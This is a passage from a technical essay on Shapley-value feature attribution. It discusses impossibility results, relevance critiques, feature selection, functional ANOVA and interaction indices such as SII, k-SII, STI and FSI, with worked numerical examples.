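Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, prove that this problem is general. Fix an input, some reference data and a neighbourhood around the input. Then take two competing hypotheses that concern only what the model does inside the neighbourhood, such as "raising this feature raises the output" and "raising this feature lowers the output". The theorem has three conditions:

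- The attribution method is complete and linear. Completeness is efficiency, measured from the average output over the reference data. If a model is a sum of one-feature functions, the two properties together make each feature's score equal to its own function's value at the input minus that function's average.
- The class of possible models is moderately rich. Whatever a model does inside the neighbourhood, the class must also contain models that do the same there but differ outside it. Neural networks easily meet this condition.
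- The reference data include values outside the neighbourhood, so that the model's behaviour there affects the scores.

Now consider any test that looks at the scores and chooses between the hypotheses. Its sensitivity is the lowest probability of answering yes among all the models for which the right answer is yes. Its specificity is the lowest probability of answering no among all the models for which the right answer is no. The theorem states that

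specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Here, "no better than random guessing" means that sensitivity and specificity add up to at most 1. If we ignore the scores and answer yes 30% of the time, we get a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7, which add up to 1. A perfect test would have 1 for both.

Models P and Q show why the limit holds. They have the same score, so any test must return yes with the same probability p for both, and its sensitivity is therefore at most p and its specificity at most 1 − p. The proof constructs such a pair for any number of features by changing the models far from the input until their scores match.

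This theorem limits what we can infer from SHAP's scores, but SHAP still satisfies completeness and linearity without contradiction. Sarpong and Commey describe the theorem as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, which is a different claim.

The theorem is also about the worst case. A positive score might correctly indicate the direction of change for most models that people train, even though it fails for some models in the class. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* tests this on trained models. On eight datasets, SHAP and Integrated Gradients often did little better than guessing at questions of this kind. The theorem also covers the practical tasks of finding changes that would reverse a decision and checking whether a model relies on a spurious feature.

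One defence of the Shapley value is that it is meant to compare the input with the reference data, not to measure slopes. The 4 points in the example correctly describe how far the output is above average. I find this defence convincing, but I don't think it justifies the common habit of reading a positive score as advice to increase the feature. The formal result covers the marginal version of SHAP and leaves the conditional version open. Switching to the conditional version would not change the scores for P and Q, because the two versions are identical when there is only one feature.

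Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model to answer it. One run with the feature set to 4 would distinguish P from Q.

### Which features can we ignore?

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, start from a logical notion of explanation. An abductive explanation is a set of features whose current values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. Dropping any feature from the set must break the guarantee. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one such set and irrelevant otherwise. Their argument also assumes that a feature should get a score of 0 if and only if it is irrelevant.

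*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), by the same two researchers, gives a small counterexample. A classifier has four features, each 0 or 1. It outputs 1 if x₁ = 0 and exactly one of x₂, x₃ and x₄ is 1, and 0 otherwise. The input to explain is all zeros, so the output is 0.

If we hold x₂, x₃ and x₄ at 0, the output stays 0 whatever x₁ is. If we let x₁ and any one of the other three vary, the output can become 1. The only abductive explanation is therefore {x₂, x₃, x₄}, so x₁ is irrelevant.

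The Shapley value calculation averages the output over all possible values of the absent features, treating each combination as equally likely. This average depends only on whether x₁ is present and how many of the other three features are.

| Number of x₂, x₃, x₄ present | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average output, x₁ absent | 3/16 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Average output, x₁ present | 3/8 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
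| Contribution of x₁ | 3/16 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |

Each coalition size has the same total weight, so x₁'s Shapley value is the average of the last row, about 0.172. The other three features get about −0.120 each. The irrelevant feature, x₁, therefore has the largest absolute score.

The scores satisfy all the axioms here. They add up to −3/16, which is the output of 0 minus the average of 3/16. x₁ is not a null player, because learning that x₁ = 0 doubles the average output from 3/16 to 3/8. The Shapley value measures how each feature changes the average output, while relevance concerns which features guarantee the output. The positive score for x₁ also makes sense, because x₁ = 0 makes an output of 1 more likely and so works against the actual prediction.

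Marques-Silva and Huang anticipate this reply and reject it, because x₁ has no role in changing the prediction either. They also checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four binary features. In 11.65% of them, an irrelevant feature had a larger score than a relevant one with the same sign for at least one input, so the sign can't explain every case.

Their other percentages are easy to misread because they count a function if the problem occurs for any of its 16 inputs. An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one for at least one input in 61.7% of functions, but in only about 10% of all function-input pairs. It ranks first, as in the example, in about 0.2% of pairs. The functions are also a complete list rather than a sample of trained classifiers.

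The opposite problem also occurs. Huang and Marques-Silva consider a classifier that outputs x₂ when x₁ = 1 and x₃ when x₁ = 0. If all three features are 1, then x₁ and x₂ form an abductive explanation, but the Shapley value of x₁ is 0. Learning x₁ raises the average output by 1/4 if we already know only x₂ and lowers it by 1/4 if we already know only x₃, and these contributions cancel.

#### The fault is in the value function

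In 2023, Marques-Silva and Huang called the whole concept of Shapley values for explainability fundamentally flawed. In *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) instead attribute the problems solely to the choice of v and keep the Shapley value.

They fix this by redefining v so that a coalition is worth 1 if holding its features at their current values guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise. In the four-feature example, only coalitions containing all of x₂, x₃ and x₄ are worth 1. This is the unanimity game on those three features, so each gets 1/3 and x₁ gets 0.

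The repair works in general because adding a feature to a coalition never removes a guarantee, so every marginal contribution is 0 or 1. A relevant feature completes a guarantee at least once, so its score is positive. An irrelevant feature never does, so the null-player axiom, which had seemed to fail, gives it the score of 0 that the critics wanted.

Requiring certainty is essential, because if we instead measured the proportion of inputs for which the prediction stays at 0, each number v in the table would become 1 − v. The scores would change sign, but x₁ would still have the largest score in absolute value.

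*The Explanation Game – Rekindled* (2025) also adopts the corrected definition, but that definition has drawbacks. Every coalition is worth 0 or 1, so the scores no longer divide the size of the prediction. A feature can be relevant because of one extremely rare input, or an impossible one. Huang and Marques-Silva had already pointed out that deciding relevance is NP-complete for a class of Boolean circuits on which exact Shapley values are quick to compute. Any score that is 0 exactly for the irrelevant features will therefore probably be slow to compute on those circuits.

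Deciding that an attribution should describe which features guarantee the prediction also leaves the scoring rule open. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (Biradar, Izza and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank that approves a loan if the applicant is over 20 and wants it for education, or has a credit score above 700, or has more than $50,000 in the bank. One applicant meets every condition, so there are three abductive explanations: age with purpose, credit score alone, and bank balance alone.

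| Scoring rule | Age | Purpose | Credit score | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of explanations containing the feature | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Same, but each explanation counts 1/size | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of the corrected game | 1/12 | 1/12 | 5/12 | 5/12 |

The first two rules are the Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel indices, which come from the study of voting power. Biradar and colleagues prove that each is the only rule that satisfies its own list of axioms. The lists differ mainly in what the scores must add up to, so we would again have to decide what the scores are for before choosing between them.

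### Is the feature related to the outcome?

*Explainable AI needs formalization* reviews evidence that Shapley values, in both their marginal and conditional versions, give credit to suppressor variables. These variables have no statistical association with the outcome but help the model use another feature. A high score is therefore not reliable evidence that a feature is associated with what the model predicts, although many people read it that way.

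Suppose we predict the weight of a lorry's load by subtracting its empty weight from its total weight, which gives the exact answer. If heavy and light lorries carry similar loads, the empty weight alone doesn't help predict the load. But if a lorry weighs 2 tonnes more than average when empty, its empty weight gets a marginal score of −2. If its load is average, its total weight gets a score of +2, so the two scores cancel.

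The conditional version shrinks these scores but doesn't remove them. If both weights are normally distributed with the same variance, the scores become +0.5 and −0.5. I think these scores are correct as an explanation of the model, because the model subtracts the empty weight. The only mistake would be to conclude that heavier lorries carry smaller loads.

### Which features should we keep?

The goal of feature selection is to find a small set of features that lets a model perform well. *Shapley Values for Feature Selection* (Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen, 2021) argues that the axioms can work against this goal. The following game shows how.

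Suppose the worth of a coalition is the improvement in accuracy, in percentage points, from training a model on those features. Features A and B are exact duplicates. Either one adds 10 points, and having both adds nothing more. Feature C always adds 4 points. The Shapley values are 5 for A, 5 for B and 4 for C, so keeping the two features with the highest scores means keeping A and B, which gains 10 points, while keeping A and C would gain 14.

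Symmetry and efficiency cause the mistake by making the duplicates share their 10 points equally, whereas someone selecting features wants to keep one duplicate and discard the other. If we add a third duplicate, the three get about 3.3 points each and C has the highest score. Someone who keeps only the highest-scoring feature would then choose C and gain 4 points instead of 10.

The scores divide the full model's accuracy fairly among its features. They don't measure how well a smaller model would do, because that depends on the worth of one particular coalition, the set of features the smaller model uses. Training models on a few promising sets of features is a more direct way to find out.

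### Does additivity mean anything here?

Kumar and colleagues question whether additivity has a natural meaning for explanations. In game theory, the sum of two games describes players who take part in both. A random forest is a reasonable equivalent because it combines the outputs of many trees, but someone explaining a single neural network has no second model to add.

A list of scores can also mislead because people read it as a list of separate effects. For example, a model might output x₁x₂, where the features are independent and both average 0. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 100, fixing either feature alone leaves the average output at 0, so the features share the output of 100 equally and get 50 each. If we change x₁ to 2, both scores rise to 100, even though x₂ hasn't changed.

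Dropping additivity would not help, because Young's theorem gives the same scores without it. The objection is therefore to using one number per feature for a model like this. It applies here to any efficient and symmetric rule, because the two features have the same marginal contributions.

### Do the scores help people?

Kumar and colleagues also argue that Shapley values are not a natural solution to the human-centred goals of explanation. The explanations seemed to help people understand a model in one of the two user studies described earlier, but did not reliably improve their decisions in the other.

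These findings are compatible because the Shapley values of a prediction depend on the model, the input and the reference data, but not on the true outcome. They satisfy efficiency whether the prediction is right or wrong. An expert may still notice that a high risk score comes from an implausible feature, but has to use their own knowledge to do so. A study in which participants predict the model's output therefore tests a different ability from one in which they catch its errors, and success in the first is weak evidence of success in the second.

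### Where the axioms do help

The axioms are most useful when the task is to account for a total. Suppose a model gives one group of applicants an average score of 0.7 and another group an average of 0.5. If we explain every applicant using the same reference data and average each feature's attributions within each group, the differences between the groups' averages add up to exactly 0.2. This follows from the efficiency axiom and holds for any model. The attributions do not show why the groups' features differ.

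Efficiency is also a reason to combine scores by adding them. *Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals* adds up the scores of all the features derived from the same signal. The totals still account for the whole prediction and stay on the same scale as the scores of ordinary features. Averaging within each signal would break this. If a signal had 100 features with scores of 0.01 each, its total would be 1, but its average would be 0.01, making it look less important than a single feature with a score of 0.02. However, a signal's total may differ from the score it would get as a single player, as happened with the pair of image distractors.

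Additivity is useful for ensembles such as random forests, because we can average the members' scores to get the ensemble's scores without running the whole ensemble on any coalition. The corrected scores of Létoffé and colleagues lack this property, because we can't in general work out what guarantees the averaged model's prediction from what guarantees each member's prediction.

Strong monotonicity supports comparisons between versions of a model. In the marginal game, a non-zero score also proves that the model uses the feature, but a feature the model uses can still score zero if its effects cancel, as x₁'s did above.

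All these guarantees apply to the quantity we chose to divide. For example, boosted decision trees often add up their trees' outputs as log odds and convert the total to a probability at the end. The scores then add up to the log odds, but converting each score separately would not give numbers that add up to the probability. To divide the probability, we have to define v as a probability from the start, and then we can no longer add the scores tree by tree.

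## What do single-feature scores hide?

Compare the running example with a model that simply adds its features:

- f = 10A + 4B + 6AB + 12ABC
- g = 17A + 11B + 4C

When all three features are 1, both models output 32, and both have Shapley values of 17, 11 and 4. But setting B to 0 lowers g by 11 and f by 22. In g, B's score is exactly what B contributes, whatever values the other features have. In f, 7 of B's 11 points come from interactions with the other features, which the score doesn't show. Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues (2023) write in *SHAP-IQ* that the Shapley value gives no information about the interactions between features.

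### Measuring an interaction

To measure how two features interact, we add both to a coalition and subtract what each would have added separately. The result is the discrete derivative of the pair. For A and B at a coalition S that contains neither, it is

Δ_AB(S) = v(S ∪ {A, B}) − v(S ∪ {A}) − v(S ∪ {B}) + v(S)

When C is absent, this is 20 − 10 − 4 + 0 = 6. When C is present, it is 32 − 10 − 4 + 0 = 18. It is also the change in A's marginal contribution when B joins. With C present, A adds 10 points without B and 28 with B, a difference of 18. Swapping A and B in the calculation gives the same result, so B's marginal contribution also rises by 18 when A joins, from 4 to 22.

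| Pair | Third feature absent | Third feature present |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 6 | 18 |
| A, C | 0 | 12 |
| B, C | 0 | 12 |

In the additive model g, all six entries would be 0.

The same step works for larger sets. The discrete derivative of all three features is the change in a pair's derivative when the third feature joins, which is 12 in every row of the table. For any set T and any coalition S that contains none of its members, the general formula is

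Δ_T(S) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |W|) v(S ∪ W), summed over all W ⊆ T

If S is empty, this is the formula for the dividend a(T), so a dividend measures an interaction with every other feature absent. More generally, Gevaert and Saeys give Δ_T(S) as the sum of a(T ∪ W) over all W ⊆ S. For A and B with C present, the sum is 6 + 12 = 18. A pair can therefore have a dividend of 0 and still interact strongly in the full input, as A and C do.

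To give A and B a single interaction score, we must choose 6, 18 or some average of the two. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, call these the pure, full and partial effects, and use the same terms for single features. The choice can change a score's sign, as they show with a language model that rates the sentiment of film reviews. In "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable", the word "but" lowers the rating when it is the only word present and raises it when all the other words are present. Its Shapley value is also positive. The pairs "bad" with "but" and "but" with "enjoyable" both have strongly positive interactions, which makes sense because "but" tells the reader to discount what came before it.

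An interaction concerns how v changes when features are present together, whereas correlation concerns which values occur together in the data. In the baseline and marginal games, the model x₁ + x₂ has no interaction, however strongly its features are correlated, and x₁x₂ can have one even if its features are independent. In the conditional game, correlations can affect interactions because the game uses them to calculate v.

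### What the sign means

Two features have a positive interaction when together they add more than the sum of their separate effects, and a negative interaction when they add less, which can happen in more than one way.

Suppose one lender approves anyone who has savings or a guarantor, and another approves anyone who has savings and has never defaulted on a loan. Let A be having savings, and let B be having a guarantor for the first lender and having defaulted for the second. The rules are then "A or B" and "A and not B". Each lender has an applicant for whom both are true, and the baseline is an applicant for whom neither is.

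| | A or B | A and not B |
|---|---|---|
| v(A) | 1 | 1 |
| v(B) | 1 | 0 |
| v(A, B) | 1 | 0 |
| Interaction of A and B | −1 | −1 |
| Shapley values of A and B | ½, ½ | ½, −½ |

With the first lender, savings and a guarantor are substitutes, so having both is no better than having one. With the second, the default cancels the benefit of the savings. The interaction is −1 and A's Shapley value is ½ in both cases, so neither number distinguishes them. B's Shapley value does, because it is positive when B is a substitute for A and negative when B cancels A's benefit.

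The additive model ½A + ½B also has Shapley values of ½ and ½, so the Shapley values alone don't determine the table. With two features, the Shapley values and the interaction together do. A's effect by itself is its Shapley value minus half the interaction, which gives ½ + ½ = 1 for both lenders. With three features, the table has seven entries besides the empty coalition, so the three Shapley values and three pairwise interactions are too few to determine it.

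### Labelling how a feature acts

Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, starts from a similar ambiguity and proposes attaching a label to each feature. The method compares the input with a row of background data by running the model on four inputs: the original input, the background row, the original input with one feature taken from the background row, and the background row with that feature taken from the original input. The differences between the outputs show what the feature does by itself, what it does alongside all the other features, and what the others do without it. Oh averages these effects over many background rows and assigns one of six labels:

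- Inactive: the feature has almost no effect, either by itself or with the others.
- Standalone: its effect is about the same in both situations.
- Amplified: the other features strengthen its effect.
- Reversed: the other features change the direction of its effect.
- Redundant: the other features weaken its effect, but can reproduce at least half of what is lost.
- Gated: the other features weaken its effect without replacing it.

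Here is how the rules apply to the examples above, with the baseline as the only background row.

| Model | Feature | By itself | With the others | The others without it | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17A + 11B + 4C | B | 11 | 11 | 21 | Standalone |
| 10A + 4B + 6AB + 12ABC | B | 4 | 22 | 10 | Amplified |
| A or B | A | 1 | 0 | 1 | Redundant |
| A and not B | A | 1 | 0 | 0 | Gated |

The labels distinguish the two models in each pair, but they don't show where the effect comes from, because the method treats all the other features as one block. The model 10A + 4B + 18AB would give B the same three numbers as the running example, even though it doesn't include C.

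#### How well the labels work

Oh tested the labels by training random forests, boosted trees and neural networks to imitate artificial functions whose correct labels were known. The alternative method inferred each label from a standard Shapley interaction index, using only the feature's individual score and its score with its partner.

| Method | Overall accuracy | Redundant cases | Gated cases |
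|---|---|---|---|
| Feature's score and pair score | 49–50% | 0% | 0% |
| Same, plus the sign of the partner's score | 91–94% | 99% | 75% |
| Oh's method | 86–88% | 74% | 76% |

The zeros make the first method look worse than necessary. It could not choose between "redundant" and "gated", but always guessing "gated" would have got the gated cases right. The second row is more informative because adding the sign of one more score was enough to beat Oh's method, although this requires knowing which feature is the partner. When Oh instead applied the labelling rules to the same index, using the total score of all the other features, accuracy was 84% to 91%, depending on the version of the rules. The Shapley scores therefore already contained most of the information, and the useful step was comparing each feature's score with the others.

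Oh searched real data on medical insurance, wine, Californian housing and bike rentals for features with nearly the same SHAP value but different labels. The comparison included only features with a clear effect and a reliable label. Among pairs whose SHAP values had the same sign and were within 10% of each other, 45% to 57% had different labels, depending on the dataset. For example, alcohol had SHAP values of 0.170 and 0.175 in two wines, but its effect was standalone in one and amplified in the other.

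In the insurance model, smoking by itself raises a smoker's predicted medical charges by about $18,800. On average, the other features increase this effect by $7,200 for smokers with a body mass index of at least 30 and reduce it by $8,800 for other smokers. Smoking therefore adds about $26,000 in the first group and $10,000 in the second. The average for the first group comes from only seven people, and it describes the model, not the actual medical cost of smoking.

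The labels also depend on how small an effect counts as negligible. By default, Oh sets the threshold at 10% of the standard deviation of the model's output. With that threshold, labels for the trained models matched those for the original functions about 95% of the time, but with a threshold of 1%, they matched only 60% to 70% of the time. The label "redundant" can be misleading, because it doesn't mean that two features are correlated. When one feature was almost a copy of another, the boosted trees mostly relied on one of them, and the copy was labelled inactive in 72% of cases. Oh did not test whether the labels help people understand or use a model.

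### Functional ANOVA

Statisticians have a much older way of separating individual effects from interactions, which goes back to a 1948 paper by Wassily Hoeffding. Functional ANOVA, short for analysis of variance, writes a model as a constant plus a function of each feature, a function of each pair, and so on:

f(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + …

The functions of single features are called main effects, and the rest are called interactions. To find the function for a set of features, we average the model's output over the features outside the set, then subtract the functions for all its smaller subsets, as we did for the dividends. Fumagalli and colleagues show that a dividend is the value of the corresponding function at the input we are explaining.

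If a model computes x₁x₂ from independent features that both average 1, its output splits into a constant of 1, main effects of x₁ − 1 and x₂ − 1, and an interaction of (x₁ − 1)(x₂ − 1). At x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, the main effects are 1 and 2 and the interaction is 2, so with the constant they add up to the output of 6. With a baseline of 0 for both features, the main effects would be 0 and the interaction would be 6.

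The interaction's sign can change as well. At x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 3, it is −2 because one feature is below its average and the other is above. Oh warns that a negative interaction at one input doesn't mean the model contains a term with a negative coefficient.

When the features are independent, the functions are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the model's output. This is where the name comes from. When the features are dependent, the variances no longer add up this way, and the marginal and conditional games give different functions. *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (2026) notes more generally that the decomposition is unique only after we fix the distribution we use to average over the missing features.

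The model x₁ + x₂ shows how large the difference can be. Suppose both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is 0.9, and both equal 1 in the input. The formulas that Fumagalli and colleagues derive for linear models then give these results:

| Game | Main effect of x₁ | Main effect of x₂ | Interaction | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, 1 |
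| Conditional | 1.9 | 1.9 | −1.8 | 1, 1 |

In the conditional game, learning that x₁ = 1 also raises the expected value of x₂ to 0.9, so x₁ by itself adds 1.9. Each main effect includes most of the other feature's contribution, and the interaction of −1.8 removes the double counting. The Shapley values are the same in both games, so they don't show this difference. Someone who saw only the conditional interaction might conclude that the model treats the two features as substitutes, when it just adds them.

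We can sometimes avoid such an interaction even when features are correlated. In 2007, the statistician Giles Hooker proposed a version of functional ANOVA that requires each function to be uncorrelated with every function of a smaller subset of its features. For x₁ + x₂, the main effects x₁ and x₂ already satisfy this without any interaction, even if the correlation is 0.9. However, these functions are hard to compute. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) derives an explicit form for them when the features are continuous and no combination of values within their range is too rare. Exact duplicates violate this condition. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (2026) covers categorical features.

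Splitting each of these functions equally among its features gives another set of Shapley values, which match the conditional ones if the features are independent. In experiments by Ferrere and colleagues, main effects and pairs often captured most of the variance in a model's output. This is encouraging for explanations that stop at pairs, but the variance is measured across a whole dataset, so a larger interaction can still matter for a single prediction, as the triple does in the running example.

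## Which interaction index extends the Shapley value?

A full list of dividends describes every interaction in a game exactly, but a game with ten features can have 1,023 dividends. An explanation short enough to read usually stops at pairs. The effects of larger groups, such as the 12 points that A, B and C produce only together, then have to be distributed among the scores for pairs and single features. An interaction index is a rule for doing this. It gives a score I(T) to every set T of up to k features, where k is the order of the explanation. The main indices all give the Shapley values at order 1, but at order 2 they can give the same set scores with opposite signs.

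### What the usual axioms leave open

Three of the axioms for single features carry over to sets of features:

- Linearity: if a game is a weighted sum of other games, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Symmetry: renaming the features renames the scores and does nothing else to them.
- Dummy: if a feature adds the same amount to every coalition, its own score is that amount, and every larger set that contains it scores 0.

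As Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar recount in *Faith-Shap* (2022), Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens proved in 1999 that any index with these properties is a weighted sum of discrete derivatives, the joint effects Δ_T(S) from the previous section:

I(T) = Σ m(|T|, |S|) · Δ_T(S), summed over all S that contain no member of T

The weights m depend only on the sizes of T and S. A rule of this form is a cardinal interaction index. In the running example, A and B have a joint effect of 6 when C is absent and 18 when C is present, so their score must be 6·m(2, 0) + 18·m(2, 1). The axioms don't determine those two weights.

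Dividends show how much freedom remains. In the unanimity game on U, a set with a member outside U scores 0 by the dummy axiom. By symmetry, the score of a set T inside U can depend only on the sizes of T and U. Call this score q(|T|, |U|). Linearity then gives

I(T) = Σ q(|T|, |U|) · a(U), summed over all U that contain T

So q(2, 3), for example, is the share of a triple's dividend that goes to each pair inside it.

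At order 1, efficiency settles the matter, because u features with equal shares must get 1/u each. At order 2, a group of u features contains u single features and u(u − 1)/2 pairs, and efficiency requires only that

u · q(1, u) + [u(u − 1)/2] · q(2, u) = 1

This is one equation with two unknowns for every group size of two or more. For a triple, each pair could get a third of the dividend and each single feature nothing, or each pair could get half of the dividend and each single feature −1/6 of it. Giving every feature its Shapley value and every pair 0 also satisfies linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency, although it reports no interactions.

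This is why no interaction index is unique in the way the Shapley value is. Each index below has a uniqueness theorem, but each theorem depends on a different additional axiom.

### SII and the recursive axiom

Grabisch and Roubens added a recursive axiom, which determines the scores of larger sets from those of smaller ones. For a pair, the interaction of A and B must equal A's score when B is always present minus A's score when B is always absent. With B always present, A adds 16 points without C and 28 with C, so A's Shapley value in the remaining game is 22. With B always absent, it is 10, so the interaction is 22 − 10 = 12. The same calculation with B's scores gives 16 − 4, which is also 12.

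*An interaction index for multichoice games* (2018) restates their theorem. Linearity, symmetry, dummy, efficiency for the single features and the recursive axiom together leave only the Shapley interaction index, or SII:

I(T) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − |T|)! / (n − |T| + 1)!] · Δ_T(S)

In terms of dividends, the index of T is the sum of a(U)/(|U| − |T| + 1) over every set U that contains T. When T is a single feature, each term is a(U)/|U|, and the sum is the Shapley value.

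We can also compute SII from random orders, as Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal explain in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019). We merge A and B into one player, put the players in a random order, and measure the joint effect of A and B when the merged player arrives. C arrives before it half of the time, so the score for AB is (6 + 18)/2 = 12. The pairs AC and BC get 6 each.

SII is not efficient beyond order 1. The single features already add up to 32, and the pairs bring the total to 56. That matters only if we want to divide the prediction. The SII value of 12 for A and B still correctly measures how much higher A's Shapley value is when B is always present than when B is always absent.

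The recursive axiom doesn't single out the Shapley value either. If we start with Banzhaf values for single features, it gives the Banzhaf interaction index, which averages the joint effects over all coalitions with equal weight.

### k-SII and SHAP's interaction values

Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, make SII efficient. They keep its scores for sets of size k and adjust the scores of smaller sets until everything adds up to the prediction. They named the result n-Shapley values, and later papers also use n-SII and k-SII. At order 2, each feature gives up half the score of every pair it belongs to:

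- A: 17 − (12 + 6)/2 = 8
- B: 11 − (12 + 6)/2 = 2
- C: 4 − (6 + 6)/2 = −2

With 12, 6 and 6 for the pairs, the total is 32.

Higher orders use the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that begins 1, −1/2, 1/6, 0, −1/30. Going from order k − 1 to order k changes the score of each smaller set T. The change is the sum of the SII scores of all sets of size k that contain T, multiplied by the Bernoulli number with index k − |T|. In the example, order 3 brings in the triple, which has an SII score of 12. Each pair's score changes by −1/2 × 12 = −6, and each single feature's score by 1/6 × 12 = 2. The scores are now 10, 4 and 0 for the single features, 6, 0 and 0 for the pairs, and 12 for the triple.

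These are the dividends. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that k-SII always gives the dividends when the order equals the number of features, so it starts at the Shapley values at order 1 and ends at the full list of dividends. A feature's score need not change steadily as the order rises. For example, C's score goes from 4 to −2 to 0.

For any order k, the share of a(U) that T receives, with t and u for the sizes of T and U, is

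Σ C(u − t, j) · B_j / (u − t − j + 1), summed over j from 0 to k − t

The interaction values that the SHAP software reports for trees are k-SII scores at order 2, so many people have used k-SII without knowing it. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) introduced these values, and *Explainable AI for Trees* arranges them in a matrix. Each pair's SII score is split equally between two mirror-image cells, and the diagonal holds what remains of each feature's SHAP value after subtracting the other cells in its row.

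| | A | B | C | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 | 3 | 17 |
| B | 6 | 2 | 3 | 11 |
| C | 3 | 3 | −2 | 4 |

Each row adds up to a feature's Shapley value, and the whole matrix adds up to 32. Anyone comparing an off-diagonal cell with an SII score from other software has to double the cell first. For a tree model, the SHAP method computes the matrix by explaining the model twice for each feature, once with the feature fixed as present and once with it fixed as absent, and taking the difference, as in the recursive axiom.

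The matrix can make plots easier to read. If we plot the SHAP value of systolic blood pressure against blood pressure itself, people with the same reading get different SHAP values because the effect depends strongly on age. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* plots the diagonal entries instead, and very little of this vertical scatter remains.

### STI and the interaction distribution axiom

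Dhamdhere and colleagues include efficiency as an axiom and replace the recursive axiom with one they call interaction distribution. It applies to games where a group U produces something only when complete. In such a game, any smaller set inside U must score 0 if it has fewer than k members. The axiom is meant to keep the effects of large groups out of the scores for small ones.

Only sets of size k can then receive the larger effects. The uniqueness proof is short. In the unanimity game on U, any set with a member outside U gets 0 by the dummy axiom. If U has fewer than k members, its proper subsets get 0 by the new axiom, so U gets the full value of 1 by efficiency. If U has k or more members, its subsets of size k share that value equally. Linearity extends this to all games.

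The result is the Shapley-Taylor interaction index, or STI:

- For sets smaller than k, I(T) = a(T).
- For sets of size k, I(T) = (k/n) · Σ Δ_T(S) / C(n − 1, |S|), which equals the sum of a(U)/C(|U|, k) over all U that contain T.

At order 2, the single features in the example get the 10, 4 and 0 points they produce alone. The pair AB gets its own 6 points plus a third of the triple's 12, for a total of 10. AC and BC get 4 each.

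STI also has a random-order version. Unlike SII's, it keeps A and B separate, and we measure their joint effect using only the features that come before both. C comes before both in a third of the orders, so the score is 6 × 2/3 + 18 × 1/3 = 10.

The name comes from the Taylor series. Suppose that each feature is present with probability p, independently of the others. The expected worth in the example is then

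g(p) = 14p + 6p² + 12p³

If we expand g(1) as a Taylor series around p = 0 and stop after the first-order term, we get 14, with a remainder of 18. The STI scores of the single features add up to 14 and those of the pairs to 18. In general, the scores at each order below k add up to the Taylor term of that order, and the scores at order k add up to the remainder.

### FSI and faithfulness

Tsai and colleagues consider both the recursive and the interaction distribution axioms less natural than Shapley's own. They start instead from the regression that produces the Shapley values, and let the fitted line include interactions. The scores are the numbers that minimise

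Σ μ(S) · [v(S) − Σ I(T) over all T inside S with at most k members]²

where μ(S) is a positive weight on each coalition. Their faithfulness requirement is that an index must solve a problem of this kind for some choice of weights.

The other axioms then narrow down the weights. Every such fit is linear in v. It satisfies symmetry exactly when the weights depend only on coalition size, and efficiency exactly when the empty and full coalitions have infinite weight, which forces the fit to match their values exactly. The dummy axiom determines the remaining weights, which are the same Shapley kernel weights as at order 1. The resulting index is the Faithful Shapley interaction index (FSI). Equal weights on all coalitions instead give a Banzhaf version, which does not satisfy efficiency.

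For sets of size k, FSI is again a weighted average of discrete derivatives:

I(T) = [(2k − 1)! / ((k − 1)!)²] · Σ [(k + |S| − 1)! (n − |S| − 1)! / (n + k − 1)!] · Δ_T(S)

For smaller sets the formula is simpler in dividends. With t and u for the sizes of T and U, it is

I(T) = a(T) + (−1)^(k − t) · [t/(k + t)] · C(k, t) · Σ [C(u − 1, k) / C(u + k − 1, k + t)] · a(U)

where the sum covers every U that contains T and has more than k members. Kim and Lee (2026), in *TT-FSI*, read this as the dividend of T plus a correction for the groups that are too large to report.

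### The same game at order 2

All these formulas are manageable at order 2. For a group of u features, where u is at least 3, the table gives the share of the group's dividend that goes to each pair and each single feature in it.

| Index | Each pair | Each single feature |
|---|---|---|
| SII | 1/(u − 1) | 1/u |
| k-SII | 1/(u − 1) | 1/u − 1/2 |
| STI | 2/[u(u − 1)] | 0 |
| FSI | 6/[u(u + 1)] | −2(u − 2)/[u(u + 1)] |

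For the running example, this gives:

| Set | SII | k-SII | STI | FSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| B | 11 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 4 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| A, B | 12 | 12 | 10 | 12 |
| A, C | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| B, C | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 56 | 32 | 32 | 32 |

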